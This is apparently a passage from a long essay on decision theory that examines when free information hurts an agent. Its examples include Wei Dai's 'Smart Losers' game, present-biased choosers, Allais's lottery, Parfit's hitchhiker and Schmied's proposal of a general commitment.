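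A normal player who meets a smart player can't tell which kind of round it is. If he cooperates, he expects 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 10 = −4. If he defects, he expects 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5, so defecting gains him 5.5 immediately. If smart players are rare, his expected later loss is still about d/(1 − d), which reaches 5.5 only when d is 11/13, or about 0.85. When d is between 1/2 and 0.85, normal players are patient enough to cooperate with one another but not with smart players.

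In that range, normal players put all the smart players on the blacklist from the start, and the smart players defect against them in return. For example, if d is 0.8 and one player in ten is smart, the average payoffs per round are:

| | Normal player | Smart player | Whole population |
|---|---|---|---|
| There are no smart players | 2 | – | 2 |
| Normal players cooperate with smart players | 1.4 | 2.35 | 1.5 |
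| Normal players blacklist smart players | 1.8 | 0 | 1.62 |

The blacklisted smart players don't cooperate even with each other, because they meet too rarely for a good reputation among themselves to be worth protecting.

If d were higher, normal players might go on cooperating with smart players, since each would fear for his own standing if he stopped. But Dai points out that this arrangement is fragile, because normal players could raise their payoff (here from 1.4 to 1.8) by changing their rule together.

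### Staying ignorant and feigning ignorance

Suppose a smart player passes as normal while the others blacklist smart players. She gets 2 from normal players in public rounds, 3 from them in private rounds, and nothing from the smart players she meets. She averages 2.25 per round, while a normal player gets 1.8 and an openly smart player gets 0, so secrecy helps her here as it did in the trust game.

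Within the model, passing as normal looks easy, because smart and normal players behave alike in public rounds. A commenter objected to Dai in 2009 that, if he were right, people should have evolved ways to conceal their intelligence. Dai replied that concealment may not have been worthwhile, because our ancestors lived in tribes full of gossip and would have had to pretend to be dumb nearly all the time, losing most of the benefits of intelligence. The commenter answered that they could still have profited by being smart in private. But in the example, those private gains are worth only 0.45 per round (2.25 minus 1.8). If the burden of needing more food and having dangerous births outweighs that gain, an animal that has to hide its extra intelligence is better off without it.

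Dai had already discussed this with the economist Robin Hanson on a mailing list in 2003. As Dai understood him, Hanson was proposing that intelligent people could avoid the social cost by either remaining dumb in certain areas or faking being dumb in all of them. Dai objected that faking it everywhere sacrifices too much of the benefit, and that remaining dumb in some areas is not an equilibrium, presumably because people would gain by secretly learning.

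Hanson (2003) replied that selective dumbness can be an equilibrium, because people who tried to fake it often got caught. If others catch a faker at the outset with probability k and blacklist her for good, faking is worth (1 − k) × 2.25, which exceeds a normal player's 1.8 only if k is below 1/5. Real ignorance can therefore be the better choice even when most fakers go undetected.

Hanson's example was economics. He suggested that evolution made people bad at thinking carefully about it to protect their cherished misconceptions about the social world. In his view, economists are unusually good at it and can't easily hide this, and others grow wary when they see economists willing to cross sacred moral boundaries. He added that economists probably are less trustworthy on average, and mentioned experiments that compare them with other people. But such a difference would not show that understanding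 economics makes people less trustworthy, since less cooperative people may be more likely to become economists.

### Whether the decision theory is to blame

In August 2009, Dai published the proposal that became updateless decision theory. In the discussion that followed, Yudkowsky told him to retract "Smart Losers", arguing that smart agents win. Dai had assumed that smart players follow CDT, and Yudkowsky agreed that more knowledge can harm a CDT agent.

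In his example, a predictor puts money in a box only if the agent will leave a smaller sum in a second box alone. The predictor sometimes fills the first box after the agent chooses and sometimes before, based on a forecast. A CDT agent that doesn't know the order may leave the smaller sum, because doing so might cause the predictor to fill the first box. If the agent learns that the predictor has already acted, it takes both boxes, but the predictor will have foreseen this and left the first one empty.

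Yudkowsky's alternative was timeless decision theory, a forerunner of functional decision theory (FDT). An agent who follows it chooses as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure wherever it is run or predicted. A smart player of this kind reasons that if defecting in private rounds is the smart thing to do, normal players will work this out, even though they can't tell which rounds are private. So she cooperates in private rounds too. If all smart players do this and normal players foresee it, everyone gets 2.

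Dai answered that for most of evolutionary history, normal players could not have simulated a smarter player's reasoning. Since their choices then don't depend on what she in particular would do, she should defect when nobody is watching. Normal players don't need game theory to mistrust her, because they will learn to after a few smart players have defected against them. Yudkowsky granted that smart players can lose if others wrongly expect them to defect, can't simulate them and yet always know who they are, but he thought this was hardly a fault that smart players could correct.

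The disagreement is narrower than it looks. Elsewhere in the same discussion, Yudkowsky said that a timeless agent defects in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma if the opponent's choice doesn't depend on its own. So if normal players judge a smart player only by what they have heard about smart players in general, and her choice gives them no information about what the others do, his theory and CDT both recommend defecting in private rounds.

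### The mutant who defects when nobody is watching

Another commenter suggested that if smart players never defected in private rounds, normal players would have no reason to become prejudiced against them. Dai replied that evolution would undo this. As long as everyone else trusted her, a mutant who defected in private rounds would average 2.5 per round, compared with 2 for an honest smart player, so her descendants would spread.

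Their spread would also harm the honest smart players. Suppose that normal players can't tell the two kinds apart, and that a share m of smart players defect in private rounds. A normal player who cooperates with a smart player then expects

(1 − m/2) × 2 − (m/2) × 10 = 2 − 6m.

When m is above 1/3, this is less than the 0 he would get if both defected, so the normal players do better as a group if they blacklist all the smart players. An honest mutant who appears later gains nothing from her honesty, because they blacklist her too. Dai concluded that a smart player's habit of defecting in private is evolutionarily stable, unlike the habit of cooperating. He argued that either timeless decision theory also recommends defecting in private rounds, or evolution could never have produced it.

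Yudkowsky accepted that evolution had not produced it, but denied that this counted against the theory, since organisms don't simulate one another. He thought evolution gave humans a sense of honour instead, because our ancestors couldn't calculate exactly when they were unobserved. On this account, honour served people who couldn't have reliably used the smart players' knowledge anyway. The account doesn't show that someone who knew exactly which rounds were private would still act honourably in them.

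Dai's argument depends on the mutant looking like everyone else. If others could recognise her, they would blacklist her alone, and honesty would be the better strategy. Yudkowsky also pointed out that a CDT agent that expects others to examine its code would rewrite itself so that it could cooperate with them. Dai replied that an agent that cannot credibly prove the change has no reason to make it, at least for a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Others would treat it the same as before, and it would only lose what it could have gained by defecting. Yudkowsky answered that others might already know its code or be able to guess it.

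### Receiving information and having others know it

Two years later, Kennaway (2011) proved a version of Good's theorem on LessWrong, in *When is further research needed?*, and summarised it as "More information is never a bad thing." A commenter, gwern, offered "Smart Losers" as a counterexample. Another, Perplexed, replied that the proof still holds, because receiving information cannot hurt you, even though other agents learning that you have received it can. Perplexed added that politicians know this instinctively and therefore seek plausible deniability.

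Neyman's theorem supports Perplexed if we hold other people's beliefs fixed. But gwern asked whether those beliefs are related to what the agent has actually learned. If they are, receiving the information hurts the agent. Perplexed replied that correlation is not causation, though he admitted that this sides with CDT against EDT.

Dai's game assumes a link between a player's ability and what others believe about it. A player who could choose whether to become smart should refuse, because she would get 0 if smart and 1.8 if not, even though the ability itself does her no harm. If the smart players could visibly bind themselves to cooperate in private rounds, normal players would have no reason to blacklist them, and everyone would get 2. Normal players would do better to blacklist them only if the smart players reserved the right to defect in more than a third of private rounds. As in the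 trust game, an unseen commitment would not help, and unrecognised updatelessness would help only if enough other smart players were updateless too.

The agent therefore lacks a way to show others that it will cooperate, and without one it may have to remain ignorant. Another example in Kennaway's thread shows how knowledge can harm an agent. A commenter called gjm imagined a blackmailer who publishes compromising pictures if the victim doesn't pay, but only if he thinks the victim might have paid. If the victim doesn't know about the threat, and the blackmailer knows this, he has no reason to publish. If the victim finds out and the blackmailer knows it, the victim must pay or have the pictures published.

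One participant, who posed as a machine that maximises paperclips, replied that learning of blackmail does not harm someone who can adopt a policy of ignoring it. A commenter called taw objected that the blackmailer might not believe in the policy and might try anyway, and recommended avoiding all such knowledge instead. The first participant pointed out that this would mean avoiding useful knowledge too, much the same drawback that Dai expected from hiding one's intelligence.

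## Choosers who disagree with their later selves

In the trust game and in Dai's game, free information hurts a player because others foresee what she will do with it. But free information can hurt someone even when nobody else is involved or trying to predict her, if her later self would use it in a way she now opposes.

### A pleasure now and a risk later

A person has present bias if she gives extra weight to whatever happens now. Suppose she counts everything later at half its value, however far off it is. Tomorrow she can enjoy a pleasure worth 5 that carries a risk of a later harm worth −20. The risk is 0.4 or 0.8, with equal probability, and she can find out today, for free, which it is.

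Tomorrow the pleasure will be immediate, while the harm will still lie in the future. If she then puts the risk at p, indulging will be worth

5 − 0.5 × 20p = 5 − 10p,

so she will indulge if p is below 0.5. Today the pleasure and the harm both lie in the future, so she halves both and values indulging at

0.5 × (5 − 20p),

which is positive only if p is below 0.25. If the risk is between 0.25 and 0.5, she will indulge tomorrow although today she wishes she wouldn't.

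If she stays uninformed, she puts the risk at 0.6, the average. Indulging is then worth −1 to her tomorrow, so she abstains and gets 0. She also abstains if she learns that the risk is 0.8. But if she learns that it is 0.4, indulging is worth 1 to her tomorrow, so she does it. Today she values that outcome at 5 − 8 = −3, before halving both the benefit and the harm. She has a 0.5 chance of learning that the risk is 0.4, so the information is worth 0.5 × (−3) = −1.5 to her today, or −0.75 after the halving.

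Impatience alone would not produce this loss. If she halved the value of an outcome again for each further step into the future, the harm would always count half as much as a pleasure one step earlier. Her two selves would then agree about when to indulge, and the information would be worth 0.25 to her today.

Secrecy can't help a present-biased chooser, because nobody else's beliefs affect her payoff. A commitment to abstain restores the payoff of 0 and, unlike A's commitment in the trust game, works even if no one else knows about it. The loss also doesn't depend on her predicting her own choice. If she wrongly expects to abstain tomorrow, she loses just as much by looking, while foreseeing what she will do lets her avoid the loss.

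Being updateless would not protect her either, if it means only judging policies by her earlier beliefs. Even before she hears the news, the policy of indulging when the risk is 0.4 is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 by tomorrow's preferences. To be protected, she would also have to keep her earlier preferences.

### What staying ignorant can achieve

In this example, ignorance does as well as commitment, but only because she wants to abstain at both levels of risk. Suppose the risk could also be 0.1, with a probability of 10%, while 0.4 and 0.8 each have a probability of 45%. Uninformed, she still abstains, because the average risk is 0.55. If she looks, she will indulge at 0.1, which she values today at 3, and at 0.4, which she values at −3. Looking is therefore worth 0.1 × 3 − 0.45 × 3 = −1.05, before the halving. If she could bind herself to indulge only at 0.1, she would get 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, so commitment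 would let her benefit from the information.

Ignorance does not help someone who would indulge while uninformed. Suppose the risk is 0.4 with a probability of 90% and 0.8 otherwise. Without further information, she estimates the risk at 0.44 and indulges, which she values today at −3.8. If she learns the actual risk, she will abstain when it is 0.8, and the expected value, again judged today, rises to 0.9 × (−3) = −2.7.

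Refusing to look today also achieves nothing if she can look tomorrow. By then the news will be worth 0.5 to her, because Good's theorem applies to a choice she makes immediately and by the preferences she has at the time. So it might seem that the information only benefits one self at the expense of another, and isn't harmful.

But free information can hurt all of an agent's selves if the choice keeps coming up. In *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device*, Carrillo and Mariotti (2000) analyse an agent who repeatedly decides whether to consume something that may harm her later, and who can learn about the harm for free. They show that if she can't commit to what she will consume and learn in future, there may be equilibria in which her successive selves stop learning before they know the truth. All her selves are better off in any of these equilibria than in the one where they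 learn everything.

Suppose we extend the example so that after each occasion there is an even chance that the same choice comes up again. On average, she can then always expect one more occasion. Each indulgence carries its own risk of harm. If she learns today that the risk is 0.4, she gains 1 by indulging now. But her later selves will know the risk too, and today she values each of their indulgences at −1.5. Looking is therefore worth 0.5 × (1 − 1.5) = −0.25.

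She will refuse to look if she expects her later selves to refuse too. If she expects the next self to look anyway, she can't prevent the later indulgences, so she does better to look now and enjoy her own. In one equilibrium, then, nobody looks, which is worth 0 to each self, and in another the first self looks, which is worth −0.25. Much like players in a prisoner's dilemma, each self wants to indulge but would prefer that they all abstain.

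A later self may also come across news that the earlier self can't control. Kitano and Yanagita (2026), in *Acquiring irrelevant information as a commitment*, study a voter who must approve or reject a candidate. She wants her decision to depend only on the candidate's policy, but knows that reputation will sway her. Suppose, for example, that she values approval at 2 if the policy is good and −2 if it is bad. Her later self adds 3 if the candidate has a clean reputation and subtracts 3 if there has been a scandal. The four combinations of policy and reputation are equally likely, and rejection is worth 0.

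If she arranges to learn only about the policy, her later self will approve a good one and reject a bad one, which is worth 1 to her now. But gossip could then lead her later self to reject good candidates and approve bad ones, each up to 60% of the time, which would lower the value to as little as −0.2. If she instead arranges to learn only about the candidate's reputation, her later self will approve a clean candidate and reject a tainted one, and no further news will change her mind, so she is guaranteed 0. The irrelevant information works as a commitment, although only a voter who plans for the worst would choose it. If she could bind herself to vote on policy alone, she would be guaranteed 1.

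### Whether people avoid information for this reason

*Information Avoidance* (Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein, 2017) takes an example from Carrillo and Mariotti. Some nonsmokers overestimate the dangers of smoking, and they may avoid accurate figures for fear of being tempted to start. According to Brocas and Carrillo (2000), such ignorance should systematically bias people's beliefs. This is presumably because people who abstain out of exaggerated fear have a motive to stop learning, so their mistakes persist.

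Golman and colleagues also describe an experiment by Huck, Szech and Wenner in which participants did tedious tasks for either €1 or €0.10 each. When participants could choose whether to learn their rate beforehand, 31.6% declined. Those who declined performed as well as participants who knew they had the high rate, and significantly better than those who knew they had the low one. Many said afterwards that they had not wanted a low rate to discourage them or a high one to put them under pressure. People who decline such information may differ from others in diligence, so the comparison doesn't show how much ignorance helped them. But they gave the reasons we would expect from people trying to manage their own later behaviour.

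People also avoid information for the opposite reason, so that they can indulge. *Strategic self-ignorance* reports an experiment with restaurant-style meals in which 58% of participants ignored free calorie information, and those at risk ate significantly more as a result. Its explanation is that present-biased people use ignorance as an excuse to indulge without guilt. A high rate of refusal is therefore weak evidence of self-control unless we also know what people did afterwards.

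### Allais's lottery

The present-biased chooser's preferences change as the pleasure comes closer. Free information can also hurt someone whose way of ranking options stays the same throughout. Ahmed and Salow show this with a version of Allais's choices, in which a fair lottery draws one of 100 tickets. The payoffs are in millions of dollars:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
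|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, bold option | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| First choice, cautious option | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Second choice, bold option | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Second choice, cautious option | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the first choice, most people take the bold option, a 10% chance of $5 million, over the cautious one, an 11% chance of $1 million. In the second, most take the cautious option, a certain $1 million. Expected utility theory doesn't allow this combination. Within each choice, the two options differ only for tickets 1 to 11, and for those tickets the two choices are identical. Under the theory's Independence axiom, a preference between two options can't depend on what they pay in cases where both pay the same.

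Suppose the chooser can find out for free whether the ticket exceeds 11. If it does, the two options in each choice pay the same. If it doesn't, both choices become a choice between a 10/11 chance of $5 million and a certain $1 million, so she can no longer prefer the bold option in one and the cautious option in the other. If she now prefers the bold option, she will abandon her original preference in the second choice, and if she prefers the cautious option, she will abandon it in the first. (If she is indifferent, she may abandon either.) So in at least one of the choices, she has a reason not to look.

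To put a number on the loss, we need a decision rule that permits these preferences. One is risk-weighted expected utility, developed by the philosopher Lara Buchak. An agent who follows it starts with the worst payoff and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function of the chance of doing at least that well. Suppose the chooser weights each improvement by the square of this chance, and that $0, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2. In the first choice, the bold option is worth 0.10² × 2 = 0.02 to her and the cautious one 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121. In the second choice, the cautious option is worth 1, while the bold one is worth

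0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901.

She therefore has the common preferences. If she learns that the ticket is 11 or lower, the bold option is worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, compared with 1 for the cautious one, so she will take the bold option in both choices. In the first choice she wanted it anyway, but in the second, looking makes her switch from the cautious option to the bold one, which leaves her worse off by 0.0099.

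She also has nothing to gain from the information. Because the options pay the same above 11, the four policies in each choice amount to two, the bold and the cautious option that she already had. Conditionality therefore holds, and Equivalence is the premise that fails, because if she looks before choosing, she may not follow the policy she would have chosen beforehand.

Ahmed and Salow explain this by returning to the government that sets taxes State by State. If the government cares about equality across the whole country as well as total income, choosing the best tax regime for each State separately may not produce the best result for the nation. Similarly, a chooser who dislikes risk cares how her payoff varies across all 100 tickets, but once she knows that the ticket is 11 or lower, she stops considering the other 89.

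Golman and colleagues describe such a case in gambling, based on work by the economist Peter Wakker. A gambler's favourite baseball team plays two games in a day, and he wants to make a bet that pays only if the team wins both. But he suspects that if he sees it win the first game, he will prefer to keep his winnings rather than risk them on the second. To make sure he sticks to his plan, he avoids watching the first game until it is too late to bet on the second.

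### Sophisticated and resolute choice

Economists distinguish several ways of dealing with a later self who will want something different. *Who Are I* (2021) separates naive people, who don't notice the problem, from those who notice it and either bind themselves or plan around it. A sophisticated chooser foresees what her later self will do and picks the best plan that this self will carry out. The paper treats this as rational when a commitment device is unavailable or doesn't help. A resolute chooser carries out her earlier plan even though the later situation favours departing from it.

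In the examples so far, a naive chooser might look because she expects no harm from it, a sophisticated chooser refuses, and a resolute chooser can look and keep to her plan. The table gives the results as the earlier self values them, leaving out the halving that present bias applies to everything in the future:

| | Present bias, two levels of risk | Present bias, three levels of risk | Allais's second choice |
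|---|---|---|---|
| Naive chooser who looks | −1.5 | −1.05 | 0.9901 |
| Sophisticated chooser | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Resolute chooser | 0 | 0.3 | 1 |

The resolute chooser gets what a binding commitment would have given her. The sophisticated chooser does as well only if she has no use for the information and can refuse it. If someone tells her the risk before she can stop them, she ends up with −1.5, the same as the naive chooser. In the Allais case, she would give up to 0.0099 in utility to stay uninformed.

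When Ahmed and Salow claim that information hurts someone with Allais's preferences, they assume that rational agents are sophisticated. They note that the philosopher Edward McClennen denies this assumption and that Buchak considers denying it. If resolute choice is rational, a chooser with these preferences can learn whether the ticket's number exceeds 11 and still take the cautious option. An updateless agent would do the same, because by its earlier beliefs the cautious option is worth 1 and the bold one 0.9901.

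The difficulty for resolute choice is explaining why the later self should cooperate. After hearing that the ticket is 11 or lower, she must turn down an option she now values at 1.65 for one she values at 1. DiGiovanni, in *Against dynamic consistency*, argues that merely intending to do something later neither binds us to do it nor makes doing it rational when the time comes. He considers the objection that we follow through on intentions constantly, since some time always passes between forming one and acting on it. He replies that in nearly all such cases, either we learn nothing relevant in between or the intention already settles what happens. Someone who works up the willpower to go to the gym, for instance, has also made going less unpleasant by the time she has to leave. Neither explanation applies to a chooser who has learned something that makes the plan look worse and is still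 free to abandon it.

Some sophisticated choosers can act as resolute choosers would. Suppose the present-biased chooser already knows that the risk is 0.4 and that her later selves will abstain only if no earlier self has given in. Indulging today gains her 1 but loses her 1.5 for each later occasion she expects. If she expects one such occasion on average, she therefore abstains without needing a commitment device.

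Information can undermine this kind of resolve. If she learned something that reduced the expected number of later occasions below two-thirds, she would indulge. Kuehn and Wambach, in *Breakdown of Will and the Value of Information*, model people who devise strategies, called will, against their own inconsistency. News of a serious illness can break their will, so a free medical test may have negative value even if nobody else sees the result. A resolute chooser in McClennen's sense would not have this problem, because she would keep to her plan without needing a future reward.

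### A similar case with imprecise probabilities

An agent that holds a range of probabilities can lose from free information in a similar way. *Can free evidence be bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) gives an example with two urns of ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but the agent has no idea how they are divided between the urns. A fair coin selects an urn, and someone draws a marble from it. A bet on black wins 3 or loses 1. Before learning which urn the coin selected, the agent gives black a probability of exactly 1/2, so the bet is worth 1. After the agent learns which urn it is, the probability of black could be anything from 0 to 1 either way, so the bet could be worth anything from −1 to 3.

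An agent who judges each act by its lowest expected utility will then decline the bet and get 0. If it is sophisticated, it will pay any price below 1 to avoid learning which urn the coin selected. As in the Allais case, a commitment to bet regardless of the news would restore the original payoff. Bradley and Steele prefer a more permissive rule, under which the agent may pay to avoid free evidence but never has to.

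### A missing device, faulty preferences or no fault at all

A binding commitment would prevent all of these losses, even if no one else could see it. This supports the view that the fault lies in missing commitment power. But changing the chooser's preferences would prevent them too. If she discounted the future at a constant rate, or maximised expected utility with a single probability for each event, she would not need to commit herself. Someone who thinks her preferences are irrational could therefore see commitment as merely a way to compensate for them.

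This charge is hard to establish in the Allais case. A common argument for Independence is that people who violate it will pay to avoid free information. A bookie could let such a person either learn for free whether the ticket exceeds 11 or pay $1 to choose without learning it. She would pay, and then take the cautious option that she could apparently have had for nothing. Ahmed and Salow collect several replies. Some philosophers answer that no such bookies exist, and that we could avoid them if they did. Others, including Włodek Rabinowicz and Buchak, reply that she does not waste her dollar, because the cautious option was never really available for free, since she would have taken the bold one if she had learned about the ticket.

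A more direct argument is that refusing free evidence is irrational, whether or not anyone exploits the refusal. In *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering*, Buchak (2010) replies that evidence can mislead, and that the gains from good evidence don't always outweigh this risk. In the lottery, learning that the ticket is 11 or lower leads the chooser to gamble, and if it is ticket 1 she ends up with nothing instead of $1 million. Expected utility theory implies that the possible benefits always outweigh such dangers, but an opponent of Independence has no reason to accept that. So defenders of the axiom can't use the value of free evidence as a premise that both sides share.

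Independence also has odd consequences. Suppose that each extra dollar matters less to someone the richer she is, and that she always turns down an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100. If she maximises expected utility, she must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any amount, however large. Ahmed and Salow deny that rationality obviously requires Independence, but they do not decide whether it does.

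Brian Hedden's view implies that nothing need be at fault. In *Time-slice rationality*, he holds that when we evaluate rationality, the relation between two momentary selves of one person is not importantly different from the relation between two people. Only the momentary selves are rational or irrational. The self who refuses to learn about the ticket and the self who would have gambled can both be rational, like the two players in a prisoner's dilemma, and there is no further agent whose conduct over time we could criticise.

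But even if nobody is irrational, we can still ask what would have prevented the loss. Two rational prisoners would be better off if they could make a binding agreement. DiGiovanni, who builds on Hedden's view, blames the earlier self's inability to bind the later one, not the later self for doing what is best from her own perspective. He also accepts that an earlier self should bind the later one if she can. Hedden's view is therefore compatible with attributing the loss to a lack of commitment power, although it does not treat that lack as a defect in anyone's reasoning.

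If a person's selves are like separate people, however, we also have to ask whether a commitment is in the interest of them all. In the Allais case it is, as long as we consult them before the news arrives. Both selves have the same beliefs at that point and use the same rule, so they both prefer the cautious option. The present-biased selves who face a single temptation disagree even then, because today's self gains 0.75 from a commitment to abstain and tomorrow's self loses 0.5. All of them benefit from the commitment only if the temptation is likely enough to return.

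## Parfit's hitchhiker and the debt that nothing enforces

The present-biased chooser loses because her preferences change. In the philosopher Derek Parfit's hitchhiker case, a stranded traveller wants the same things throughout, to stay alive and to keep his money. He dies anyway, because the driver who could rescue him can tell that he won't pay once he is safe.

In Parfit's example, a traveller's car has broken down in a desert at night, and the only other driver nearby is a stranger. He has nothing to give her now, but he promises her a reward if she drives him home. Parfit assumed that the traveller never does what he believes will be worse for himself, and that he cannot lie convincingly. Once he is home, paying will be worse for him, so he knows that he won't pay. The driver can tell this and leaves him there. Parfit considered the objection that the traveller could decide to keep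 his promise, since the decision would save his life. He answered that you cannot decide to do something you know you will not do.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) put numbers on the case in *Functional Decision Theory*. The driver wants $1,000 from a cash machine in town, dying is as bad for the traveller as losing $1,000,000, and the driver detects lies with 99% accuracy. In town, a follower of CDT keeps the money because paying can no longer get him anything. A follower of EDT keeps it too, because he already knows he is safe and learning that he is $1,000 poorer would only be bad news. If they foresee this in the desert, neither can honestly promise to pay.

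Someone who would pay does far better. Suppose the driver takes 99% of the travellers who would pay and 1% of those who wouldn't. A traveller who would pay can then expect

0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990,

and one who wouldn't can expect 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) = −$990,000. The driver doesn't have to be this good. In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020), she is right only 70% of the time, and paying still comes out ahead, at −$300,700 against −$700,000. With these stakes, it is better to be someone who pays as long as she is right more than about 50.03% of the time. Arbital's *Parfit's Hitchhiker* adds that this driver, unlike the predictors in most such puzzles, has an understandable reason to make a forecast. She is selfish too, and doesn't want to chase the traveller through a small claims court.

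### The blindfolded passenger

Information makes the traveller worse off, though it may not look that way. He refuses to pay only because he can see that he has reached town.

Suppose the driver blindfolds her passengers. Before setting off, she asks a random one in a hundred to send her $1,000 by phone and abandons anyone who refuses. For each of the others, she predicts, always correctly, whether they would pay if asked. She drives those who would into town and asks them there, and she leaves the rest behind. The passengers know all this but can't tell where they are when she asks.

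A blindfolded follower of CDT gives a 1% chance that his rescue still depends on paying. Paying costs him $1,000 and gains him 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000 in expectation, so he pays. The driver foresees this and takes him to town, and he loses only the $1,000. (He can't consistently expect to refuse. If he did, he would know that the driver would never take him to town, so her request for money would prove that he was still in the desert.)

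Without the blindfold, he pays if he sees the desert, but he would keep his money if he saw the town. The driver knows this and never takes him there. He can therefore expect

0.01 × (−$1,000) + 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) = −$990,010.

Looking out of the window is free but leaves him $989,010 worse off, so beforehand he should be willing to pay nearly that much for a blindfold. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point about followers of EDT, using a variant of Newcomb's problem that they regard as equivalent to the hitchhiker's. An updateless agent doesn't need a blindfold, because it pays no matter what it sees.

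The passenger still has every policy he had without the view. If he paid no matter what he saw, the driver would foresee that too, and the passenger would again lose only $1,000. So, as in the Allais case, Conditionality holds and Equivalence fails.

The hitchhiker would do even better than with a commitment if he could see through the blindfold without the driver suspecting it. He would then pay only in the desert, and his expected loss would be $10. But a driver who reads people well enough to predict them would probably notice, so the hitchhiker can't count on this. The blindfold is also not always as good as a commitment. If the chance that his rescue still depended on paying were below 0.1%, a follower of CDT would refuse to pay even with the blindfold on. As in the trust game, ignorance commits an agent to an act only if that act looks best while the agent is ignorant.

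### Four ways to be someone who pays

A traveller who can see where he is can still get out of the desert if something else makes him pay:

| | Why he pays in town | What the driver must be able to tell |
|---|---|---|
| Traveller with an enforceable contract | A court would make him | That the contract is valid |
| CDT agent that rewrote itself in the desert | Its new rule requires it | That it has rewritten itself |
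| Resolute chooser | He adopted the plan in the desert | That he keeps to his plans |
| Updateless agent | Paying is the best policy by its prior | That it follows such policies |

Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, distinguishes two senses of "binding". An agent may have an extra option that settles its later acts, or it may have the willpower to carry out its plans. The contract is an extra option. A traveller who has signed it can follow CDT throughout, since refusing to pay in town would now bring him a lawsuit. Willpower can't help a traveller who always follows CDT, because carrying out a plan to pay without a contract would violate CDT.

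All four pay the $1,000, and they reach town only because the driver can tell that they will pay. Suppose she couldn't tell who would pay and took half of all travellers at random. A disposition to pay would then cost $500 on average without improving anyone's chance of rescue. An updateless agent would work this out from its prior and keep its money, and the others would have no reason to bind themselves to pay.

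The contract, however, is easier for the driver, because she only has to read a document. Even an updateless agent would therefore benefit from one. If the driver mistakes 1% of honest travellers for liars, an updateless agent has an expected loss of $10,990, but with a contract that nobody could doubt, it would lose exactly $1,000. It should be willing to pay up to $9,990 for the contract, or up to $299,700 if she mistakes 30% of honest travellers for liars. Updatelessness costs nothing, but it fully replaces the contract only if the driver never misjudges anyone who would pay.

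### One general commitment

People can't draw up a contract for every situation of this kind, and many come as a surprise. In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026), Schmied proposed that we deal with them all at once by committing now to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Schmied calls this the great commitment. On this reading, decision theory studies which choices are rational, and a separate subject, commitment theory, studies how we should make our future selves act irrationally.

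A traveller who has made the great commitment arrives in town and wishes he could keep the $1,000, but he pays because he would have bound himself in advance to do so. He doesn't have to believe that paying is rational or that it affects the driver's earlier decision. Updatelessness is then a commitment device that he adopts by resolving once, and it covers every later case.

This kind of resolve may not hold. Schmied compares it to telling yourself in the evening to get up early, which can get you out of bed even if you don't feel like it in the morning. DiGiovanni's objection to resolute choice applies here too. One of Schmied's readers replied that he would hand over a few hundred dollars because his past self wanted him to, but would not burn to death for that reason, even though the great commitment requires it in a case called Bomb. The hitchhiker's debt is closer to the few hundred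 dollars, so this limit may not matter in his case.

Yudkowsky objected that a CDT agent that makes a grand commitment becomes what people on LessWrong call Son-of-CDT, not an FDT agent. CDT values a commitment only for its effects, so the agent binds itself only with regard to predictions that the commitment can still influence. If the driver studies the traveller's face after he has committed himself, the commitment covers her prediction and he pays. If she decided beforehand, from an old recording of him, CDT gives him no reason to include her. Schmied had anticipated the point and argued that it hardly matters for humans, because nobody has been predicting them in enough detail to tell whether they would later make the grand commitment or adopt FDT. That may be true, but Son-of-CDT and FDT still differ in theory.

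Wei Dai raised a different complaint in the discussion of the LessWrong version. He didn't want to concede that we should force our future selves to be irrational until someone had ruled out the more elegant account that we should simply do what is rational at all times. Schmied replied that rationality might have two facets, one for decisions and one for commitments. Dai asked whether there was any reason to believe this other than that it makes updateless ideas easier to accept.

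The philosopher Kenny Easwaran gave a reason in a comment on Schmied's essay. He thinks that CDT is right about which act is rational and FDT is right about which decision algorithm is rational. Newcomb's problem shows that, contrary to what we naively expect, the rational algorithm sometimes produces an irrational act. Easwaran compares this to the conflict between judging single acts by their consequences and judging rules by theirs. He added that he had been hinting at the point in his academic papers, including a recent one with Ben Levinstein and Ted Shear. On his view, the traveller is right to become someone who pays, but acts irrationally when he pays.

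Schmied disagreed with Easwaran because defenders of FDT hold that paying is itself the correct act, and Schmied thinks they are right. The essay offers the commitment reading as a way for academic decision theorists to accept nearly all of FDT's advice. Schmied doesn't finally endorse that reading, arguing that nobody can say what is rational here without metaphysics, such as a view about whether other possible worlds are real. In *Decision theory and metaphysics*, the introduction to a series on the subject, Schmied says that the metaphysics FDT's defenders need happens to be true.

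### A traveller who never committed

Suppose the traveller is unconscious when the driver finds him. She reads his diary, predicts that he would pay, and takes him into town. He wakes up there and hears what happened. He has promised nothing and has never thought about cases like this one.

The great commitment doesn't cover him, because he never made it. He could make it now, but from his present point of view that would only cost him $1,000. Easwaran's view implies that it would have been good for him to have an algorithm that makes him pay, but that gives him no reason to pay if he doesn't have one. If he ought to pay, the reason can't depend on anything he did beforehand.

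Meacham describes a decision theory that supplies such a reason. It grew out of an argument about whether missing commitment power is at fault in cases like these. In 2004, Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne used that diagnosis to defend standard decision theory against some awkward examples. In one of them, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one at a time. Each piece is worth its size to her, so the whole apple is worth 1, but she loses 10 if she takes infinitely many pieces. Taking any given piece makes her better off whatever she does about the others, so she takes them all and ends up with −9. If she could bind herself, she would take, say, the first hundred and stop. Arntzenius and his colleagues concluded that Eve does badly because she cannot bind herself, not because the theory is wrong.

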